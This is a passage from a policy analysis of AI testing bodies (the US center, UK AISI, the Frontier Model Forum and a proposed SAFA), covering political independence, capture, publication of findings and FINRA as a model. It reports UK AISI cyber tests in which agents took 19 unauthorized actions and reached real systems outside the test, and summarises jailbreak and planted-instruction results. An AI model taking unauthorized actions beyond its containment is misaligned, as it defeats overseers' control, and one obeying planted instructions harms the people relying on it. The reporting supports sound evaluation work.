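Gilardi and Maggetti judge independence in practice by signs such as partisan appointments, an agency's vulnerability to politicians, and politicians' influence on its budget, organization and decisions. The US center did badly on most of these in 2026. Its budget is an exception, since Congress kept the appropriation flat throughout.

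### Three heads in four months

The US center needed a director at the start of April 2026, and Collin Burns held the job for four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

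The Commerce Department's account is milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction. It also cites people familiar with the matter, who said Burns was still completing his onboarding when the department chose someone else. On either account, it is very unlikely that he lost the job because of poor performance.

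His replacement, Chris Fall, was a more conventional choice who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on July 20 after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. It then made NIST director Arvind Raman the center's acting director as well, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The center still had no permanent leader in early November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

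Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has the technical background for the job, but he now supervises himself. He also has to run the rest of NIST, and an acting head has less standing than a permanent one to resist a request from the White House. Fall's resignation is weaker evidence of political pressure than Burns's removal, since people resign for many reasons.

### The decisions on Fable and Mythos

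In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models, to users abroad. Straight Arrow News reported that the department cited national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, saying the company had addressed the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

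The center belonged to the department that issued the order and had some of the government's best AI testers, but people outside it settled the matter. Transformer describes a struggle among officials, business leaders and former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles took his concerns seriously and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

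Officials reportedly briefed Fall on the model's abilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he also discussed with senior Anthropic executives how to restore access. So the center provided technical knowledge and a negotiator, but its test results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

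It was reasonable for others to make the final decision, since export controls involve trade and diplomacy, which a testing laboratory knows little about. But a government that restricts a model because it is dangerous should be able to explain how its own tests informed the decision, and this one has not done so publicly. In July, the White House also started Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies. NDTV points out that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but left out the center.

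### Closer to the White House

The administration then planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, The Information reported in October. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

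This explanation is plausible. The decisions on Fable and Mythos had been chaotic, and the officials responsible had made little use of the center. Lutnick had also apparently agreed to share control. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

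The White House could have improved coordination without having testers report to political advisers, by requiring decision-makers to read the center's assessments or giving its director a seat at their meetings. Findings normally pass through NIST, a scientific agency with a long history of measurement work, before they reach politicians, but the new arrangement skips that step. The two former officials who told the Associated Press in November about informal reporting to a White House office did not describe any written rules for it. Without such rules, it is hard to know who could ask for what.

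The plan has also become harder to follow because its personnel keep changing. Cairncross lost his job in November. Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for it, according to a person familiar with the change cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, then became acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. He also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate the government's work on AI. If the October plan still holds, some of the center's senior staff will answer partly to the director of national intelligence.

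Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, worries that this approach treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Intelligence officials have information about foreign hackers that the testers need, but are not used to explaining themselves to the public.

### UK AISI and its ministers

UK AISI has the same formal score as the US center but has had much less turmoil recently. No public account describes ministers forcing out one of its directors. The clearest case of political steering is the change to its name and remit in February 2025.

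Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The AI Security Institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and some critics saw the new name as another attempt to please Washington.

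The institute's leaders argued that security had been their focus from the start, and much of their earlier work supports this. The change probably affected what the institute could have done later more than what it was already doing. But a researcher there who wanted to test whether a model treats job applicants unfairly would now struggle to justify it, because the new remit leaves out bias.

UK AISI is also close to the center of government. Jade Leung has a second role as the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former interim director had worked at GCHQ. Critics of the US center worry about similar ties, but the British ones seem to have brought influence without much visible interference. One difference is that Leung has a public title and announced responsibilities, while the American staff report informally. Another may be that no British government has yet fallen out with a frontier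 developer as badly as the Trump administration did with Anthropic. If one did, UK AISI would have no more legal protection than the US center had.

### Capture theory

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. He argued that industries seek regulation that benefits them, for instance by keeping out competitors, and usually get it because they care more about the outcome than anyone else does.

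Suppose a rule is worth $10 million to each of six companies and costs 120 million people 50 cents each. The companies' total gain and the public's total loss are both $60 million. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists and get to know the regulator, but hardly anyone will write a letter over 50 cents. Officials therefore hear from the companies every week but almost never from the public.

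Later researchers added subtler routes to capture. Officials may depend on a company for information, or may come to share its engineers' outlook because they attended the same universities and talk regularly. These routes seem more relevant to AI testers than Stigler's, since an institute without regulatory powers cannot keep anyone out of the market. It can still help a company by describing a flaw too mildly, recommending weak standards, or giving legislators the impression that the problem is already being handled.

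Accusing an agency of capture is easier than proving it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), propose a demanding test. An accuser should say what policy would have served the public, show that the agency moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move. Gilardi and Maggetti list more everyday warning signs, including frequent contacts, staff who move between agency and industry, and a budget too small for the job.

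### Have AI companies captured the institutes?

Both institutes show warning signs of company influence. They hire from the companies they test, talk to them constantly, and need their permission to see unreleased models. The US center's small budget adds to the risk, because testers with little time and computing power must rely more on what a developer tells them. The British government announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on the same day it renamed its institute.

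Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research organization Data & Society, makes a stronger accusation against the US center. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), she argues that the 2025 reorganization turned a body meant to work with academics and civil society into one that mainly serves technology companies. The center's duty to resist foreign regulation supports her argument, since opposing another country's safety rules does not seem to help anyone test a model. However, the center kept most of its old tasks, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

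It is also unclear whether companies caused the changes. Oduro recalls asking at a November 2023 workshop for all of the new institute's working groups to address civil society's concerns. NIST did not do so, and it later turned the planned group on society and technology into one on safety and security. The neglect of bias therefore began before Trump returned to office. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* relays a Wired report that staff were told in early 2025 to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in models and to favor "America First" work. Those instructions match the president's complaints about "woke AI" better than any demand from developers.

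The treatment of Anthropic is evidence that AI companies have not simply captured the government. A captured government would not have blocked the best models of one of the largest AI companies, or removed a director because he used to work there. But this evidence mostly concerns the White House, and a measure against one company can benefit its rivals. Transformer reports that several business leaders were among those who influenced the decision, though there is no public evidence that a competitor asked for the restrictions.

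The best evidence that UK AISI has not been captured is that it finds flaws and companies acknowledge them. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that the US center found. The companies write these documents themselves and may have left out some findings, but a thoroughly captured institute would probably have found fewer flaws.

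None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test, which would require examples of an institute softening or burying a finding at a company's request. No such examples are public, but that is only mildly reassuring, because most tests are confidential and any examples would be unlikely to surface. Gilardi and Maggetti found that European regulators were not systematically captured, but those regulators had legal powers and oversaw more than a handful of companies.

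Gilardi and Maggetti also argue that companies should find it harder to control an agency that politicians already control closely. This is reassuring about the US center only if the administration wants strict tests, because companies that win over the White House do not need to control the center as well. In its September accord with AI companies, the administration asked them to police themselves, and by early November it had not explained how it would check that they did, according to the Associated Press. In June, it had also stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Democrats have accused the administration of being too deferential to technology companies at times. A center that follows such an administration's wishes could serve the industry's interests without any improper contact with it.

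### The case for political control

Independent regulators stand outside what Gilardi (2007) calls the "chain of delegation", which runs from voters through parliament and government to the administration. Voters can punish a president who ignores a dangerous model, but not a tester with a ten-year term. This is the main argument for political control, and it is a serious one, because decisions about frontier models affect national security, jobs and relations with other countries, and nobody elected the people who run evaluations to weigh these against each other.

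Experts also have their own interests and blind spots. Someone who has studied biological weapons for years may want to hold back any model that can answer some virology questions, even if it would help thousands of doctors. Elected officials can set priorities for such an expert, ask whether a test was worth the money, and replace a director who performs badly. Gilardi himself warns that independence reduces democratic control, which is justified only if independent agencies get better results, and that researchers do not know whether they do. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent both formally and in practice and had more than 2,500 employees, but it failed to prevent the financial crisis of 2008.

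Closeness to power can also make a tester more useful. In June 2026, the US center was fairly distant from the White House, which largely ignored it. If its staff now work with the president's advisers every day, their warnings may at least reach someone who can act on them.

These are good arguments for letting politicians decide what an institute studies and what the government does about the results, but much weaker ones for letting them influence the results. A president may legitimately decide that a model's benefits outweigh a risk of cyberattacks, but voters can judge that decision only if whoever estimated the risk was free to do so honestly. Britain treats its official statistics roughly this way. Ministers decide economic policy, while a 2007 law put the statisticians under a board that answers to Parliament.

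Legal protection of this kind needs limits on dismissal as well as a fixed term. The US commissioner of labor statistics serves a four-year term, but in August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, on the day her bureau published weak employment figures. He claimed without evidence that she had rigged them. The head of the US center does not even have a fixed term.

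## What can each kind of body see, and what does it publish?

The easiest way to judge a body's independence in practice is to look at what it publishes. UK AISI has the best record of releasing findings that its founders, its funders or the companies it tests would rather have kept private. The US center has published harsh findings about Chinese models but almost nothing critical of American ones since 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum has published no criticism of a member. However, what these bodies can publish about unreleased models depends on what developers let them see.

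### How testers get access to a model

Pre-deployment access lets an outside body test a model before its release. The present arrangements date from the 2023 Bletchley summit, where companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute.

Access starts with a voluntary agreement. The US center signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Britain has a similar arrangement with Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, from December 2025, promises closer work with UK AISI, and UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a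 separate research agreement covering shared data and joint publications.

These documents describe aims more than procedures. Neither government appears to have published a complete testing agreement, so outsiders must infer what happens after a developer signs from announcements and accounts of individual tests. A developer can prevent testing by refusing to sign, except in the EU, where the Commission can demand access.

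The developer decides which version of the model testers get. Developers often give the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to answer. They also need a version with its safeguards in place to find out how well those safeguards work.

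The developer also decides how much time the testers get. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, President Trump's June 2026 order provides for up to 30 days of early access, and an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. Thirty days may be enough for automated tests, but it is little time for an uplift study, which needs human participants. A developer can offer less time or change the model after the tests.

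The institute then runs its tests in confidence. The American agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. State institutes can use secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that a company or charity can't get. The UK government gave this access as a reason for founding its institute, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* repeats the argument. Institutes can also share results with each other. In 2024, UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and sent the result to its American counterpart, according to SC Media. A developer can end a test by cutting off access, and the institute's government can end it by telling the institute to stop.

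The developer usually learns about serious flaws before the public does, so that it can fix them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work from 2025 in which OpenAI took one business day to fix flaws that the US center had found. UK AISI's findings led to more than a dozen fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI reported on these collaborations themselves, so the accounts emphasized problems that had been solved.

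Developers have good reasons to check a draft report for mistakes and trade secrets. But correcting a model's name is very different from softening a conclusion, and outsiders can't tell whether the agreements give developers the right to do either.

Under the new American system, an official could keep a finding even from the model's developer. In a letter to two White House officials, Republican senator Budd (2026) points out that the June order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

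An institute can publish its findings in its own report, and the developer can describe them in the documentation for its model, where it controls the wording. British ministers and White House officials can overrule their institutes on whether to publish. Even a developer with no formal veto can hint that it may give the institute less access to its next model.

### UK AISI: from color names to company names

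UK AISI was cautious at first. In May 2024 it published test results for five publicly available models, identifying them only by color names such as Red and Purple. All five were highly vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, but customers could not tell which company had made which model.

By 2026, UK AISI was naming the companies whose models it tested. In cyber tests from July 25 to 28, agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took actions the testers had not authorized, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Agents reached real systems outside the test, though the institute found no resulting harm.

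This disclosure is fairly good evidence of independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI both contribute to UK AISI's Alignment Project. It was also awkward for the institute, whose own precautions had not contained the agents, and a body that cared mainly about its reputation might have kept quiet.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published cyber results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. Its broader assessments include a report on frontier AI trends that draws on two years of research, according to Computer Weekly.

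This record has limits. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI: helping governments understand the risks and helping developers make their systems more secure. It does not list informing the public, although the institute's founding document promised "publicly accountable evaluations". A finding about an American company's model also causes British ministers little political trouble. The institute's independence would face a harder test if it had to report that a chatbot the government had just bought for the health service was unsafe.

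### The US center: mostly Chinese models

Since its renaming in June 2025, the US center has published evaluations of several Chinese models. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared that September. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions planted to distract them from their task.

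The center named four American models in this evaluation, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but used them only for comparison. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". The center's founders evidently had no objection to these findings, so publishing them is weak evidence that the center is independent, even if every number is right.

In *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, NIST's CAISI judged Moonshot AI's model to be the most capable from China at its release, but still behind the leading American models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and published the results on May 1.

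The center had published similar evaluations of American models earlier. In late 2024, under its original name, it worked with UK AISI to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment, and the two institutes published reports on both models. The American testers got around the Claude model's built-in safeguards in most cases, and they published that finding even though Anthropic had given them access voluntarily. The center does not appear to have published a full report of this kind on an American model since it was renamed.

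Politics is one likely explanation, since the administration instructed the center in its AI plan to evaluate Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish the results. There is also a practical reason, which is that developers like DeepSeek let anyone download their models' weights. The center doesn't need permission to test these models and has no future access to lose. Access can't be the whole explanation, though, because UK AISI depends on the same American companies and still names them.

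By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, but it had published only a handful.

### The halt in June 2026

A week after the June order, the White House restricted even this small output. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. The center could continue testing internally.

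The White House had also told the center to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement contained no attack methods or detailed test results, so it is hard to see how removing it protected national security. Officials may have wanted to avoid publicizing arrangements that the order was about to change.

AI companies don't seem to have demanded the halt. According to Ramkumar, OpenAI and other companies were talking to the administration about preserving the center's power. This suggests the main threat to the center's publications in 2026 came from the government that created it.

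Members of both parties objected. Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research where possible, arguing that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick why the government had blocked the reports. He also complained that the center no longer published findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own plan had told it to study. Three months later, the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

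The center can evidently still publish methods and at least some results about Chinese models, so the Associated Press's report that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On July 23, the center and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, which they updated in August. On November 24, the center asked for comments on draft guidance for uplift studies, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

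NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) names the Chinese model it tested but not the stronger American ones. The testers had models attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The higher score is arguably more worrying for a safety tester. However, the testers had turned off safeguards that the public versions of the American models have, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

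A private partner has published some other results. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center, after testing about 30 frontier models on it. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. These results are useful, but Scale is a poor substitute for a public tester that publishes its own findings, because Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

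Unpublished findings were a problem at NIST before 2026. At a computer security conference in October 2024, researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. NIST completed a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it after Trump took office, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). The report was one of several AI documents NIST held back because they might conflict with the new administration's policies.

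### The Forum: public advice, private warnings

The Frontier Model Forum publishes short briefs and longer technical reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities. These are useful to a company setting up its own tests, but they describe practices in general terms and do not compare the Forum's members or identify which of them follow the advice.

The Forum does its more sensitive work under the information-sharing agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to the companies' systems, and dangerous capabilities in their models. Sharing is voluntary, so a member can keep an embarrassing flaw to itself. Felstead notes that there are "very few public details" about how the agreement works. Outsiders don't know whether recipients can tell which company sent a warning, or whether anyone checks that they acted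 on it.

Antitrust law explains some of the companies' caution about what they tell each other, because rivals can use shared information about costs or future products to avoid competing. It doesn't explain why the Forum publishes so few statistics about the warnings.

Two of the Forum's members have been more open on their own. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and both published the results, including unflattering ones. Anthropic, for example, found some of OpenAI's models too willing to help with simulated misuse. Competitors can evidently criticize each other in public and still cooperate, so the Forum could probably organize similar tests if its members wanted it to.

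| Body and output | Names a company? | Unfavorable? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, safeguard tests, 2025 | Yes, with the companies' cooperation | Yes | More than a dozen fixes |
| UK AISI, cyber tests, July 2026 | Yes, Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | More debate about compulsory testing |
| US center, joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Yes, Anthropic | Partly | No public record of a specific fix |
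| US center, security tests, 2025 | Yes, OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI fixed the flaws in one business day |
| US center, reports on Chinese models, 2025–26 | Yes, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | Mostly | Questions from Congress, but no known fixes |
| US center, unpublished tests of American models | Not public | Unknown | Unknown |
| Frontier Model Forum, briefs and reports | No | No | Hard to measure |
| Frontier Model Forum, private warnings | Not public | Presumably | Better safeguards, according to the Forum |

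### How much secrecy is justified?

Some secrecy is sensible. Criminals can use a working method for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards until the developer fixes the flaw, and for longer if other companies' models share it. Test questions also need protection. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale kept the DualChem data private so that models would not have seen it before testing. Confidentiality also encourages candor, as the Forum's defenders argue.

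The need for continued access is a harder argument to assess. Suppose an institute publishes a damaging report and the developer responds by withholding its next model. The public has the report, but the institute can't check a more capable model for dangers. An institute might reasonably keep quiet about a minor flaw to preserve its access. But if it always keeps quiet, developers will learn that they can control it by threatening to withhold their models.

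Secrecy can also mislead people even when everything an institute publishes is true. Suppose an institute tests 20 domestic models and five foreign ones, and finds serious flaws in 12 of the domestic models and three of the foreign ones. The rate is 60% in both groups. If it publishes only the foreign results, readers will learn of three flawed foreign models and no flawed domestic ones, and many will wrongly conclude that the domestic models are safer. They also couldn't tell if someone had softened or withheld a domestic result.

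An institute can usually publish results without publishing methods. For example, UK AISI's count of unauthorized actions does not help an attacker. An institute could also keep a public list of every evaluation it completes, with the developer's name, the date and the reason for withholding any results. It could delay an entry until the model's release to protect commercial plans. The list would take almost no effort to keep and would at least show the public how much was being withheld.

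The argument from continued access would be much weaker if the law required developers to provide their models, since they could no longer punish an institute for an unwelcome report by withholding them. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out such a law, according to eWeek. Ministers could still block a report, so the law would also need to protect the institute's right to publish.

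## Would a self-regulator supervised by the state be more independent?

A self-regulatory organization is a private body, funded by its members, that makes and enforces rules for an industry, often under a public regulator. One for AI would probably be more independent of the companies than the Frontier Model Forum is, if the law required companies to join and a public regulator could overrule it. Politicians could still influence it through that regulator. In late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), but without mandatory membership or a public regulator that could overrule it, both of which are essential to FINRA.

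### How FINRA works

FINRA oversees about 3,300 American brokerage firms and more than 600,000 people who work for them. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit that operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and is funded by its members' fees. It took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis is the Maloney Act of 1938, which lets associations of brokers register with the SEC and regulate their own members. Federal law also requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join such an association, and FINRA is the only one open to brokers in general. A broker that FINRA expels therefore has to give up most of its business.

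Compulsory membership makes industry funding much less of a threat to independence. A firm that resents an investigation can't withdraw its fees without leaving the industry, and if it leaves, FINRA still collects fees from thousands of other members. The Forum's membership is voluntary, and it has only six members.

Public governors hold a majority of seats on FINRA's board. The board appoints them, and they can't have significant business ties to the industry. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, and three of those seven seats are reserved for firms with no more than 150 brokers, so big banks can't fill every industry seat. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

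The SEC has final authority over FINRA's rules. FINRA must submit proposed rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. For most major changes, the SEC then has 45 days to decide, which it can extend to as many as 240. The SEC can also rewrite a FINRA rule on its own initiative.

FINRA's enforcement staff bring disciplinary cases to a panel, usually one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the business. The losing side can appeal within FINRA, and a firm or person that FINRA has punished can then appeal to the SEC and after that to a federal court.

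### FINRA's record

In the early 2020s, FINRA barred roughly 200 people a year. Its largest penalty came in June 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered the company to pay customers about $12.6 million for misleading information, outages and careless approval of risky trading. Robinhood was a paying member of FINRA, so an industry-funded body can evidently punish one of its funders.

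FINRA's punishments don't always keep bad brokers out. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied its public records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that 7% of American advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

A serious failure of independence involved FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which also owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices for many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it.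 NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

State supervision worked in that case, but only after two professors found the problem in public price data. Outsiders have no comparable data on unreleased AI models, so an AI self-regulator would have to publish much more than the Forum does before anyone could detect its failures in the same way.

FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. FINRA had no authority over the investment-advice business where the fraud took place. The SEC had that authority and had received detailed warnings, but it missed the fraud too, so having a second regulator did not help.

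### The constitutional challenge

American courts let private bodies help enforce federal law only if a government agency stays in charge. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the broker Alpine argued that FINRA had too much power of its own. A FINRA panel had ordered Alpine's expulsion in 2022 after finding, among other things, that it had charged customers unreasonable fees. Alpine had raised one account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of continuing the violations and started a faster process to expel it.

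In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the faster process until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. Immediate expulsion would probably have destroyed the company before any government official looked at the case. The ruling was preliminary and fairly narrow. The court let FINRA continue its hearing and did not decide whether FINRA's whole structure was constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

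Another appeals court struck down part of a similar arrangement for horse racing in 2022, because the public agency could approve or reject the private authority's rules but not change them. A few weeks later, Congress gave the agency the power to change them. An AI self-regulator that could block models would probably need a law giving its supervising agency the same power. It might also have to wait for a public official's approval before a block took effect, which would be a problem if the model were about to cause harm.

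### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He wanted industry to fund it, the federal government to oversee it, and independent members to make up most of its board. He had already discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped it would be running by the end of the year.

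Under this plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The body would write the test procedures and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to run them, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. If the tests revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026).

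Reviews would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved effective, developers would have to go through it to deploy a model in the United States. The voluntary stage would add little to what the US center already does, since President Trump's June order also offered up to 30 days of voluntary early access. The proposal's main attraction is the compulsory stage, which would give the body control over market access similar to FINRA's.

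Several technology executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, quickly supported the idea, according to Fortune (2026). But the leaders of the other two companies now planning SAFA favored other approaches. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency, while OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an American-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

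Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The new body would have answered to the SEC. The SEC has long experience supervising a self-regulator, but it has little experience testing AI, and its powers come from securities laws. An executive order could have set up a voluntary scheme, but the government would very likely have needed an act of Congress to require developers to join.

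The White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped stall it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

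The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight. Their current plan, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), has none, and they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out what companies must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Some doubted that the US center had enough resources for testing, but they had not worked out how SAFA and the center would divide the work.

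SAFA's planners discussed a politically mixed list of possible leaders, including former Trump AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, former Biden science adviser Arati Prabhakar, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. One candidate for scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who advises the US center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He is highly qualified, but his board seat would be an obvious conflict of interest if he advised on OpenAI's models.

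By early December 2026, the companies had not publicly named a chief executive, published a charter or explained who would fund SAFA. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and planned to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so they may choose auditors before SAFA exists to certify any.

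| | FINRA | Hassabis's design | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leaders? | The board appoints its public majority; members elect most industry governors | Independent majority on the board; method of appointment unclear | Founding companies are considering candidates; permanent method not announced |
| Who pays? | Member firms, which must belong | Industry | Not announced |
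| Who approves the rules? | The SEC | Federal oversight, in a form still to be settled | No government approval planned |
| Who can punish? | FINRA, with review by the SEC and courts | Eventually, failing the review could keep a model off the US market | Not announced |

SAFA is closer to the Forum than to FINRA on every row. If its three founders shared the cost equally, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving and still sell its models.

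### Antitrust law without a statute

SAFA would face the same antitrust risks as the Forum if its members agreed to pause development or shut out a rival. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, anyone whose business suffers from an unreasonable restraint of trade can sue for three times the loss. A shared test is usually lawful because courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition.

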